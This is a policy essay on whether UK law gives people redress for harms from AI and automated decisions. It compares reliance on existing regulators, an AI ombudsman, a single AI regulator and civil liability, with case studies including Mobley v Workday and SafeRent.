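Narayan said some of these routes were much better than others in capacity and efficiency. He also worried that people who cause harm will automate faster than regulators, and mentioned a new fund to build regulators' AI skills. When Lord Murray suggested that the private-law and consumer-law light on the minister's dashboard was blinking yellow rather than green, Narayan replied that the government needed to watch the question very closely.

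Dame Chi Onwurah asked about a gap analysis, a systematic check of which harms from AI the current rules miss. A Commons committee had called for one in 2023, and the previous government had agreed to do it. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at where the gaps on AI were. His department had instead considered harms one at a time, and had found a gap in the Online Safety Act for some chatbots and moved to close it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had reviewed their own rules, and accepted that his confidence did not extend to other sectors.

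The lack of a gap analysis weakens the claim that existing law is enough, though it does not prove that there are gaps. The claim covers the whole economy, and the minister responsible for AI knew of nobody who had checked it. He also could not say how anyone monitors the safeguards for solely automated decisions, or how people can seek redress when an organisation fails to provide them, and offered to write to the committee about both. These questions came at the end of a long session and partly concerned other ministers' work. Still, the Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar view of government as a whole in May 2026, warning that the government cannot yet measure whether oversight of AI is working (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*).

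### Three meanings of "gap"

People who say that the law has gaps, and people who deny it, often mean different things. A gap can be any of these failures:

- **No law applies.** The organisation has done nothing unlawful, however bad the result.
- **A law applies but nobody enforces it.** The regulator lacks the money, the information or the will to act.
- **A law applies but the affected person cannot use it.** They do not know what happened, cannot prove it or cannot afford to sue.

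The minister answers only the claim that no law applies. Two analyses by the law firm AWO for the Ada Lovelace Institute help show how common each failure is.

### Shifts, mortgages and benefits advice

For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), AWO considered three imagined uses of AI that cause unintended harm. An employer uses a system to manage shifts, a lender analyses biometric data as part of a mortgage application, and the DWP offers benefit applicants advice from a chatbot. AWO asked five questions about each and gave these answers:

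| Question | Shift management | Mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law set requirements in advance? | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Is a regulator likely to prevent the harm? | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Could the person discover and prove the harm? | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Does the person have a legal right to redress? | Medium | Good | Medium |
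| Can they enforce that right in practice? | Impractical | Practical | Practical |

The worker and the mortgage applicant both have rights under the UK GDPR and the Equality Act. The mortgage applicant is better protected because the lender must also follow the FCA's rules, and because the Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints for free. The worker would have to bring a civil data protection claim or go to an employment tribunal, where only people with a protected characteristic or the right employment status can claim. Some of the harm to the worker is not unlawful. AWO found no claim for a general worsening of working conditions, which is the most likely result of badly planned shifts.

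AWO rated the mortgage applicant's chance of discovering and proving the harm as poor, worse than the worker's. A sector regulator evidently does not make an opaque model easier for a customer to understand. The applicant can still get redress because the ombudsman can ask the lender for evidence that she could not obtain alone.

The benefits chatbot is the clearest case in which people may be able to get redress without relying on a regulator. AWO thought the ICO was very unlikely to prevent the harm, since it takes a light-touch approach to public bodies. But AWO judged redress practical, because claimants can appeal benefit decisions, use the DWP's own compensation scheme and then go to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. This complaints route is free, though the compensation scheme is voluntary and may not cover all their losses.

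These ratings are one firm's judgement of three invented cases and do not measure how often such harm occurs. AWO assumed that Parliament would pass a data protection bill. That bill lapsed in 2024, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change to the rules on automated decisions. The worker can now report underpaid hours to the Fair Work Agency for free, and the ICO has stronger powers to investigate. Neither change gives the worker a free way to challenge the shifts themselves.

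### Four AI assistants

AWO's second analysis, published on 1 December 2025 in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *The Regulation of Delegation*, concerns what the institute calls Advanced AI Assistants. These are apps built on large general-purpose models that hold fluent conversations, adapt to the user and take on human-like roles. Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, sets out the four scenarios:

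- A wellbeing assistant fails to notice that a user's mental health is getting worse and does not direct them to professional help.
- A personal assistant manages a user's purchases and investments against the user's financial interests.
- An assistant linked to a legal centre gives wrong advice on housing or benefits claims, and the user loses income.
- A companion app gradually reinforces a user's political views until they become more intolerant.

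The lawyers examined how sector rules and general laws, including data protection, consumer, contract and human rights law, would apply to each scenario. The results were worse than in 2023. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes the finding that the law of England and Wales offers "no meaningful protection". Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* quotes a milder line from the same report, that the protection is insufficient and the laws that do apply are an awkward fit.

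The scenarios show two of the three failures. In some, no law applies. UK rules on medical devices cover an assistant only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so they probably don't cover one sold as emotional support. The law also provides no clear remedy for emotional harm or for a change in someone's political opinions.

In other cases, a law applies but the user would struggle to rely on it. Data protection law entitles them to general information about how a company uses their data, but not to an explanation of why the assistant gave a particular answer. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that the developer fell below a standard of care that no court has yet defined for assistants. A user who trusts an assistant may also not notice that it was wrong, or may weaken their case by acting too late to limit the loss.

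The taskforce, writing eight months later, was more optimistic than AWO about negligence. Part of the disagreement is over how much a lack of precedent matters. But the taskforce was mainly asking whether a judge could decide such a case with existing principles, whereas AWO was asking whether an ordinary user could ever get one before a judge. English law may well give judges the principles they need while leaving ordinary users unable to bring a case.

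### Which failure the evidence supports

Narayan and the regulators are right that data protection and equality law apply in almost every sector, so some law usually covers decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and benefits. The exceptions are narrow and include, besides the worker's shifts, automated decisions that harm groups without using their personal data. AWO has analysed such decisions, including an algorithm that the Metropolitan Police used to allocate patrols. If software sends more officers to a neighbourhood without processing data about anyone who lives there, the ICO has nothing to enforce, though the Equality Act may still apply.

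The claim that no law applies is much stronger for advice from chatbots. This matters for the existing-law view because many people now use them, and the government's plans to close the legal gap for chatbots cover illegal content, not bad advice.

The evidence of weak enforcement is good, and some of it comes from the regulators. AWO concluded in 2023 that nobody could realistically expect the ICO and the EHRC to enforce their laws thoroughly enough to protect people reliably from AI harms. In the DWP fraud case, according to Lord Murray, the government learned of the discrimination because campaign groups challenged the algorithm, so the public body that owed the duty did not find the breach first.

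The rejected job applicant's main problem seems to be that he cannot use the law he has. Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told MPs and peers that the ways of exercising data and human rights "will not function for most people". Ravi Naik, AWO's legal director, put the cost of upholding one's rights against a private company at seven figures. He must mean heavily contested court cases, since an employment tribunal charges no fee, but even a far cheaper case would cost more than most people could hope to win. Both men work for organisations that want reform, but their account matches the minister's own list of routes, most of which end in a lawsuit.

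### Would more money be enough?

Defenders of existing law can reasonably reply that if regulators enforce too little because they are short of money, the answer is to fund them. Stephenson told the committee that this was the first thing the government should do, and that regulators also need money to work together. A new regulator would need funding too, and would spend its first years recruiting staff and writing guidance, while the ICO could use the same money to audit more employers immediately. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants new institutions but also recommended significantly more funding for existing regulators.

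Money alone would not solve the enforcement problem. AWO blamed a lack of powers and information as well as resources, and said of the ICO and the EHRC that "They have not always made full use of the powers they have." The ICO's new power to demand technical reports should help with information, but how often it uses that power will depend on its priorities as much as its budget. The American retreat on disparate impact was a political choice that a larger budget would not have prevented.

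Funding would do less for people who cannot use the law. A better-funded ICO could investigate more complaints but still could not award the job applicant compensation. Naik suggested extending legal aid, which pays for some people's lawyers, to claims against private companies. That would help people with serious losses to sue, and it would not require a new institution. It would not make sense for someone like Mr M, who won £100 from Bank of Scotland, because the lawyers would cost many times the amount in dispute.

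The Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed with the minister in its report of 14 September 2026. It accepted that many laws may already apply to AI systems, but called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that the gaps between regulators leave some people without redress. It also objected that developers can pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to find or prevent a fault. This is a weakness in a law that considers only who made the decision, because an employer may be fully answerable for a biased tool that it can neither inspect nor repair. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, called for legislation covering the whole supply chain and a single AI regulator to enforce it.

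## The case for an AI ombudsman or a single AI regulator

People who reject the minister's argument usually want a new public body, but they disagree about what it should do. A regulator makes rules for organisations, checks whether they comply and penalises those that do not, whereas an ombudsman settles disputes between a person and an organisation. A regulator could therefore order a faulty screening tool off the market without helping the applicants it had already rejected, while an ombudsman could compensate one of those applicants but leave the tool in use.

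### How the Financial Ombudsman Service works

Parliament created the Financial Ombudsman Service under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, and the firms it covers fund it through an annual levy and a fee for each case. Banks pay £650 per case after the first three, according to Credit Connect's *FOS complaints hit a two year low following overhaul of rules*, and they pay even if the customer loses, so a bank has good reason to settle a £100 complaint early.

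Since April 2025 the service has also charged professional representatives, such as claims management companies, £250 for each case beyond their first ten in a financial year. It wanted them to bring better evidence and drop weak cases.

If the firm does not settle the complaint first, the ombudsman applies the "fair and reasonable" test. The ombudsman must consider the law, the FCA's rules and good industry practice, but can find against a firm that broke no law. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed narrowing this test, so that a firm that followed the FCA's rules would count as having treated its customer fairly.

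A customer who accepts the ombudsman's final decision can enforce it in court, and one who rejects it can still sue. The firm cannot appeal on the merits and can only ask a court to review whether the ombudsman acted lawfully. The FCA limits the size of awards, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS annual complaints data and insight 2024/25* (2025). For complaints made in 2025/26 about events since April 2019, the limit was £445,000. The ombudsman can recommend more, but the firm does not have to pay the excess.

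The service publishes its decisions and complaint figures for individual firms. It must also give the FCA any information that would help the FCA do its work, and the FCA can act on a problem across the whole industry. When very large numbers of customers complained about commission lenders had paid to car dealers, the FCA paused the handling of those complaints while it worked on an industry-wide response.

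The Financial Ombudsman Service received 214,600 complaints in 2025/26, resolved more than 224,000 and upheld 30% of them, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. The year before, it received 305,700 and upheld 34%. About 82% of the 2025/26 cases came from customers or their friends and family, without a professional representative.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's uphold rate for April to June 2026 was 26%, or 30% without complaints about car finance commission, so most complainants lost (*Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases first quarter 2026/27*). The overall rate depends heavily on which complaints arrive, so it is a poor guide to how often banks treat people unfairly. The service closed 51% of that quarter's cases within three months of starting to investigate, which few courts could match.

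### An ombudsman, an authority and a regulator

In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute recommended that the government explore an AI ombudsman to support people harmed by AI. This proposal comes closest to addressing the rejected job applicant's problem, but it leaves most of the design for ministers to develop.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a quite different approach in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill. As he explains in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, the bill would set up an AI Authority to coordinate the existing regulators, identify gaps between them and monitor risks that run across the economy. The Authority would carry out the gap analysis that Narayan could not produce, but it would not decide individual complaints.

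Holmes (2025), in *AI Regulation Report*, makes the case for the bill through eight people, including a job seeker and a benefit claimant. They are archetypes drawn from real situations, so they illustrate the harm but not how common it is. The job seeker would probably benefit only later and indirectly, if the Authority found the gap and Parliament then filled it. Holmes also cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of the public support an independent regulator. That is strong support for the general idea, but it does not show whether people want a body to police companies or one to hear their own complaints.

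### What the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended

The most detailed proposal is in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report of 14 September 2026. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions. It concentrated on three rights that AI puts at risk: equality, privacy and an effective remedy.

The committee found that people often do not know an organisation has used AI on them, and that the systems are so opaque that it is unclear why they produced a particular result. It also found too few effective ways to challenge the decisions. One of its examples was software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

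*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations and reached 39 conclusions. The committee wants an AI Bill that sorts systems by risk. Uses such as planning a social event would carry light duties, while a system with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before it could be supplied or used. Both developers and deployers would have to take steps to prevent harm. The Bill would ban some uses, including subliminal techniques and inferring people's emotions.

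Prior approval would let a regulator stop a screening tool from reaching the market, which neither the ICO nor the EHRC can do. Whether recruitment software needed approval would depend on which systems Parliament chose to cover. The committee suggested the EU's AI Act as a starting point for the duties on high-risk systems, and the Act lists recruitment as high-risk.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for clearer law and stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions. It said that a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. The ICO already takes that position in its draft guidance. Putting that view in an Act would make it harder for an employer to argue otherwise, and perhaps harder for a minister to relax the test by regulation. A stricter test would still not help the worker with the faulty clock, because his manager did review the records.

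The committee also recommended a single, independent, statutory AI body. It would be the central point of contact for anyone with a concern about AI, monitor harms, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. A central contact point would deal with one of the obstacles that Pi and Proctor describe, since the job applicant could report his problem without first working out whether it belonged to the ICO, the EHRC or a tribunal.

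The powers listed in the committee's summary are those of a regulator and do not include ordering an employer to pay compensation or reconsider a rejected candidate. Sobel said the committee wanted to make sure that "avenues of redress will be available", but a body with only the listed powers would give the applicant a better place to report the problem and still leave them to sue for a remedy.

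The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December, when campaigners published the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). Its ten signatories, from groups including Big Brother Watch, JUSTICE and the Public Law Project, urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to introduce a bill. Their minimum demands include an independent oversight body with enough power and money to hold organisations to account, but not an ombudsman.

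In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to pass a narrower law, on the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, it has not published a bill. In published evidence to the committee's inquiry, a witness quoted the government's description of the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". Such a law would not cover the software that sifts CVs.

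A new AI regulator might do little for individuals, because much of the political pressure for one now comes from fear of the most advanced systems. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in how the UK handles AI safety and security. Liability and redress is one of them, and others include access to unreleased models and the power to stop a dangerous model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights itself wants to ban very powerful systems that could escape human control. A regulator responsible for everything from superintelligence to tenant screening might reasonably give a rejected tenant's complaint low priority.

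### Complaints schemes that businesses can leave

Several UK industries have consumer complaints schemes that businesses are not legally required to join, and their record is a warning to anyone designing an ombudsman for employers. Which?'s *Strengthening ADR frameworks* (2025) reviews alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which means settling disputes through a neutral third party instead of a court. In finance and energy, the sector's regulator oversees a single ombudsman scheme that every firm must join. In home improvement and used car sales, businesses choose whether to join a scheme, and the Chartered Trading Standards Institute approves the schemes for all such unregulated sectors.

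Many businesses choose not to join alternative dispute resolution (ADR) schemes. Which? cites government research from 2018, in which 70% of the consumers who had gone to court without trying ADR said that the trader had refused to take part. Where several schemes compete for members, they have an incentive to offer businesses lower costs or more lenient rulings. Often a scheme can do no more than expel a member that ignores a ruling, which leaves the consumer who won the case unpaid. Some schemes also charge the consumer a fee.

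Airlines show that having a regulator does not guarantee redress. The Civil Aviation Authority regulates aviation, but no law made airlines join a complaints scheme. Ryanair left one scheme, AviationADR, after it had ruled against the airline several times. Other airlines also opted out, and at that time around 20% of UK passengers had no scheme to complain to. The government has since said it intends to make participation mandatory.

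The EU ran an online platform for consumer disputes and required every online trader to link to it, but traders could refuse to use it. Few traders took part, and the EU has closed the platform. Requiring employers to tell rejected candidates about an ombudsman would achieve just as little if employers could decline to cooperate.

Which? campaigns for compulsory schemes, some of its evidence is several years old, and it studied ordinary purchases rather than automated decisions. That last difference probably makes the findings more worrying for job applicants, who may not know that anything went wrong, whereas a passenger knows when a flight is cancelled. An employer also has less reason to satisfy someone it does not intend to hire than a business has to keep its customers happy.

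Compulsory membership would not make people aware of the scheme. Which? reports that only about 20% of consumers recognise the term ADR. Even in telecoms, where a regulator oversees the schemes, Ofcom found that companies told customers about them as little as 19% of the time.

### Which decisions would an ombudsman cover?

The ombudsman's remit would work better if it listed types of decision, such as recruitment, dismissal, tenant selection and account closure, and covered any case in which software scored, ranked or filtered the person. If the remit were "AI", many cases would begin with an argument about whether the software counted as AI. If it were solely automated decisions, an employer could try to avoid it by adding a human reviewer. Applicants rarely know whether software scored, ranked or filtered them, so the ombudsman would have to accept the complaint first and then ask the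 employer.

An ombudsman limited to AI decisions would give a free hearing to a man rejected by careless software but not to one rejected by a careless recruiter, which is hard to justify when both have been treated equally badly. One justification is that software repeats its mistake across thousands of people. Parliament could instead cover all recruitment decisions, but it would then be creating an employment ombudsman with a far larger caseload, and the case for that does not depend on AI.

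The ombudsman would also need a standard to judge against. In finance, "fair and reasonable" has a detailed meaning because the FCA and the industry have written so many rules about lending. Recruitment has few rules beyond discrimination and data protection law, and private employers are otherwise largely free to choose whom they like. An ombudsman could still answer narrower questions, such as whether the software read the CV correctly, and whether the employer explained the decision and reviewed it when the applicant asked. It should probably not rule on whether the applicant was the best candidate.

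A regulator could issue codes of practice that would make an ombudsman's job easier, which is a good reason to have both. The ICO's promised code could provide some of this help without a new regulator.

### Who would pay?

The Financial Ombudsman Service can collect its levy because the FCA keeps a register of the firms it supervises and can punish a firm that doesn't pay. No such register exists for employers. Parliament has solved a similar problem for private landlords, most of whom belong to no industry body either, by providing for a national database of landlords in the Renters' Rights Act, as well as the compulsory ombudsman. The nearest equivalent for employers is probably the ICO's list of organisations that pay its annual data protection fee, and a small addition to that fee could fund an ombudsman.

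Case fees raise a harder problem. If the company that receives 10,000 applications for 100 roles paid the same fees as banks, and 1% of the 9,900 people it rejected complained to the ombudsman, it would owe £62,400. That might persuade it to check its screening tool properly, or to pay off every complainant regardless of merit and leave the tool as it was.

The awards would usually be small. An average applicant to that company had a 1% chance of a job, so even a proven fault would have cost them little in expected earnings. They might get an explanation, a fresh review and a payment like Mr M's £100.

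### Overlap, evidence and binding decisions

A new ombudsman should not hear complaints that an existing one takes. If it took every complaint involving AI, the woman refused a loan could choose between it and the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the two might disagree. Limiting the new body to decisions that no other free body can put right would avoid this, provided it passed on misdirected complaints instead of turning people away. Overlap with tribunals would need a different solution because tribunals have short time limits. An applicant who waited for the ombudsman's answer could lose the right to bring a discrimination claim unless the law paused the time limit.

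An ombudsman with the legal power to demand evidence from an employer would still find it difficult to get, because the employer often does not have it. The ombudsman would need the same power over the developer, which may be abroad and may claim commercial secrecy. The ombudsman could at least see the material in confidence, much as the EU's highest court has said a data protection authority or court should.

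A simpler rule is to find against an employer that cannot explain its decision. Mr M won that way. The rule would make employers insist on proper documentation when they buy software, but it would not reveal whether the software was biased, which takes tests on many people's results. The Financial Ombudsman Service describes itself as quick and informal. An ombudsman that worked that way would be badly placed to run such tests and would have to pass suspicious patterns to a regulator with engineers, at which point the complaints would also start to be used as statistics.

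Decisions should bind the employer if the applicant accepts them. The EU's dispute bodies for online platforms cannot force a platform to comply, and businesses easily walk away from the consumer schemes. But a decision should not order the employer to hire the applicant, because by then the employer has usually promised the job to someone else who did nothing wrong.

### Would a new body be worth it?

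The objection that a new body would duplicate existing regulators is much stronger against a single AI regulator than against an ombudsman for uncovered decisions, because no existing body does the ombudsman's job for rejected job applicants. Supporters of a single regulator often reply with Baroness Chakrabarti's comparison between AI and medicines, which is a reasonable argument for checking risky systems before anyone uses them. But the medicines regulator does not compensate patients. Someone injured by a drug generally has to sue the manufacturer or find a special payment scheme, so an AI regulator on this model would still leave rejected job applicants with a gap in redress.

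Critics can also say that few people would use an ombudsman, because few would suspect a fault. This is a serious objection to relying on complaints alone, but it applies equally to courts and tribunals, which take far more of the complainant's time.

A cheaper alternative to a new institution would be for Parliament to let the ICO order compensation when it upholds a complaint about an automated decision. The ICO already knows the subject, and almost every such decision about a person uses personal data. However, it would then be advising employers, policing them and judging individual claims against them, roles that are divided between the FCA and the ombudsman in finance. It would also need much more money, since it already says it cannot investigate every complaint. A separate fee charged to employers for each case would cover part of this. The ICO would also have to keep its decisions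 on individual complaints apart from its enforcement work.

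## The case for civil liability: negligence, discrimination and product claims

The main attraction of civil liability is that a harmed person can already sue an organisation for compensation, whereas Parliament would have to legislate to create an AI ombudsman. The claimant does not need a regulator to take up the case, and a court can award money, which neither the ICO nor the EHRC can do. Organisations that no sector regulator covers also face the threat of a lawsuit. An employer that might have to compensate thousands of rejected applicants has good reason to test its screening software before using it.

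In principle, insurers add to this pressure by charging careless companies more, but that may not happen with AI. Louise Hooper, a barrister, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in December 2025 that US insurers were asking their regulators for permission to exclude widespread AI liabilities because they could not quantify the risk. The threat of liability also puts pressure on companies only if claimants can win.

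### Negligence and the lost chance of a job

To win a negligence claim, the rejected job applicant would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, breached it, and so caused him a kind of loss that the law compensates. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on how such claims apply to AI, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind the courts, and it does not cover data protection or public authorities (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

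The applicant's biggest obstacle is establishing a duty of care. Courts readily find a duty to avoid injuring people, but a lost job opportunity is usually pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. CMS's *UKJT consultation* explains that a claimant can recover pure economic loss only if the two sides had a special relationship, which typically requires the defendant to have taken on responsibility for the claimant's interests.

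In Kapfunde v Abbey National (1998), an English case close to the applicant's situation, a doctor read a job applicant's medical questionnaire and advised the bank that she was likely to take more sick leave than average. The bank turned her down. The Court of Appeal held that the doctor owed her no duty of care, because the doctor was advising the bank. A developer whose software scores CVs for employers is in much the same position. The applicant's best reply is Spring v Guardian Assurance (1994), in which the House of Lords held that an employer must take care when it writes a reference. But that employer had a past relationship with the man it wrote about, which the developer does not have with the applicant.

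If a court did find a duty, the applicant would next have to show that the employer fell below the standard of a reasonable employer. The ICO's finding that many employers had not fully assessed their tools for bias might help him, but an employer could answer that it reasonably relied on the developer's assurances.

A rejected job applicant would also have to show that the mistake caused him a loss. The usual test asks whether the loss would have happened "but for" the breach, and if 10,000 people applied for 100 jobs, most of the 9,900 rejected would have been rejected anyway. Courts sometimes compensate a lost chance instead, but only if the chance was real or substantial, and 1% may be too small. Even if a court accepted it, 1% of a year's pay in a £30,000 job is £300.

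The final statement covers causation more fully than the draft did. Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) discusses how a claim might succeed when the "but for" test fails, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the statement also covers duties an organisation cannot delegate in more detail. Both points could matter to a patient injured by medical software, where several companies' mistakes may have combined, but neither gives the job applicant a duty of care to rely on.

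The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was less confident than the taskforce. In a 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, it warned that as systems become more autonomous and harder to explain, nobody may be legally liable for some harms. It mentioned giving some AI systems legal personality as a radical option but made no firm proposals. This disagreement hardly affects the job applicant, because his negligence claim would be just as weak if a careless recruiter had misread his CV.

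A negligence claim is more likely to succeed when a customer relies on a company's own chatbot. In 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812 to a man after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal readily found a duty of care because the man already had a relationship with the company. A user of a general chatbot would find it harder to persuade a court that the developer had taken responsibility for a particular answer.

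### Discrimination and the first step of proof

Discrimination law compensates people for lost job opportunities, so it avoids the problem of economic loss. Under the Equality Act, the claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could conclude that the employer discriminated. The employer then loses unless it proves that it did not.

In Royal Mail v Efobi (2021), Mr Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria, had applied unsuccessfully for about 30 other jobs at the company, mostly in IT. Royal Mail did not call as witnesses the managers who had rejected him. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to infer anything from their absence, and Mr Efobi lost. By contrast, Bank of Scotland's failure to explain its reasons was enough for Mr M to win at the Financial Ombudsman Service.

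Indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact, suits software better. In Essop v Home Office (2017), ethnic minority candidates passed a promotion test at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the difference. By the same reasoning, job applicants would not have to explain how a model works. But they would need the pass rates, which the Essop claimants had from a report on the test. Private employers have no general duty to publish such figures for their screening software.

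### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of these claims is a United States lawsuit against Workday, a large supplier of human resources software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023 instead of the employers that had turned him down. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

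US discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and the agents of employers, and Workday argued that it was none of these. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it, and the EEOC then supported his argument that a software vendor could be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that employers have traditionally decided whom to reject, and that a vendor that takes over that job is responsible for how it is done. A spreadsheet that only applies an employer's filter does not take part in the decision in the same way.

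The judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, so the case concerns disparate impact. The EEOC's retreat from such claims in 2025 did not end the case because it is a private lawsuit.

Dorrian reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* that Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a group in May 2025. Her preliminary ruling allowed applicants aged 40 or over who had applied since September 2020 to be notified and to join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. More than 15,000 people have joined.

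Workday has since lost several attempts to narrow the case. In March 2026, according to HR Dive, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, though she dismissed some other claims with permission to correct them. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the lawyer Bussing thought that commentators had made far too much of the order. In July, Workday also failed to get permission for an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

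The ruling of 22 June 2026 may have wider effects. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin held that, under California's employment discrimination law, a vendor acting for an employer can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. She also let applicants outside California rely on that law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. This partly solves the problem of split responsibility, because the applicant can sue the company that understands the software. The UK's Equality Act also makes an employer's agents liable, but nobody seems to have tested that rule against a software vendor.

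The applicants have found it much harder to get evidence than to establish that the case can go ahead. They asked for Workday's bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants, but a magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Attorney-client privilege protected the bias tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge found that Workday did not control the customers' data, although some customers had told the applicants to get it from Workday. She did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's law firm advises companies to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers, which would keep the results from future claimants too.

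On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse permission for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

- Each customer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features, and two different companies built them.
- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that the features ever scored or ranked them.
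- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

Some of these points are strong, but several follow from the missing data. The applicants' lawyers share the blame for that, since the court had criticised them for pursuing evidence slowly, including evidence from Workday's customers. After almost four years, no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. If she agrees with Workday, people who joined the age claim would have to sue alone or give up.

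### SafeRent and Eightfold

A case against the tenant-screening company SafeRent ended with a payment to the claimants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent, and evidence that she had paid on time for about 16 years. In 2021 a building's management company rejected her because of her SafeRent score. The lawsuit alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but the court refused to dismiss the main housing discrimination claims.

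The court approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing and paid about $2.3 million, roughly half of it to the claimants' lawyers. It also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords its score for applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score for them. Landlords could still see the underlying records, but they could no longer automatically reject a voucher holder based on a standard score. This restriction applies nationwide, so it also protects tenants who never complained, which an ombudsman deciding Louis's case alone could not have done.

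The settlement has limits as a precedent. The case never reached trial, so no court ruled on whether the score was discriminatory. The case also relied on disparate impact, which the federal government no longer wants to enforce.

In January 2026 two job applicants brought a claim that does not require proof of discrimination. They sued Eightfold, whose software rates candidates for employers, in a California court. They say Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside sources and scores each applicant from zero to five on how well they match a job. They argue that this makes it a consumer reporting agency, so the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitled them to see their reports and dispute any mistakes. Eightfold denies collecting data from social media and says it uses what candidates and employers provide.

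If the applicants succeed, a person whose CV was misread by software would have a claim for the first time, whether or not the mistake was discriminatory. The fixed sums that the Act allows for wilful breaches also make a class action affordable. A win would not help where an employer's own software scores only the CV the applicant submitted.

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. In the UK, these rules come from the Consumer Protection Act 1987. They apply mostly to tangible products, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), so they do not cover most standalone software. The Law Commission began a review of the Act in 2025.

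The EU has gone further by treating software, including AI systems, as a product under Directive 2024/2853. The directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) contrasts the directive and the EU's AI Act with the UK's reliance on existing principles.

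The directive was written with the problem of proof in mind. If a claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must protect trade secrets. The claimant still has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect if:

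- the company does not disclose the evidence it should;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use.

Once the claimant proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

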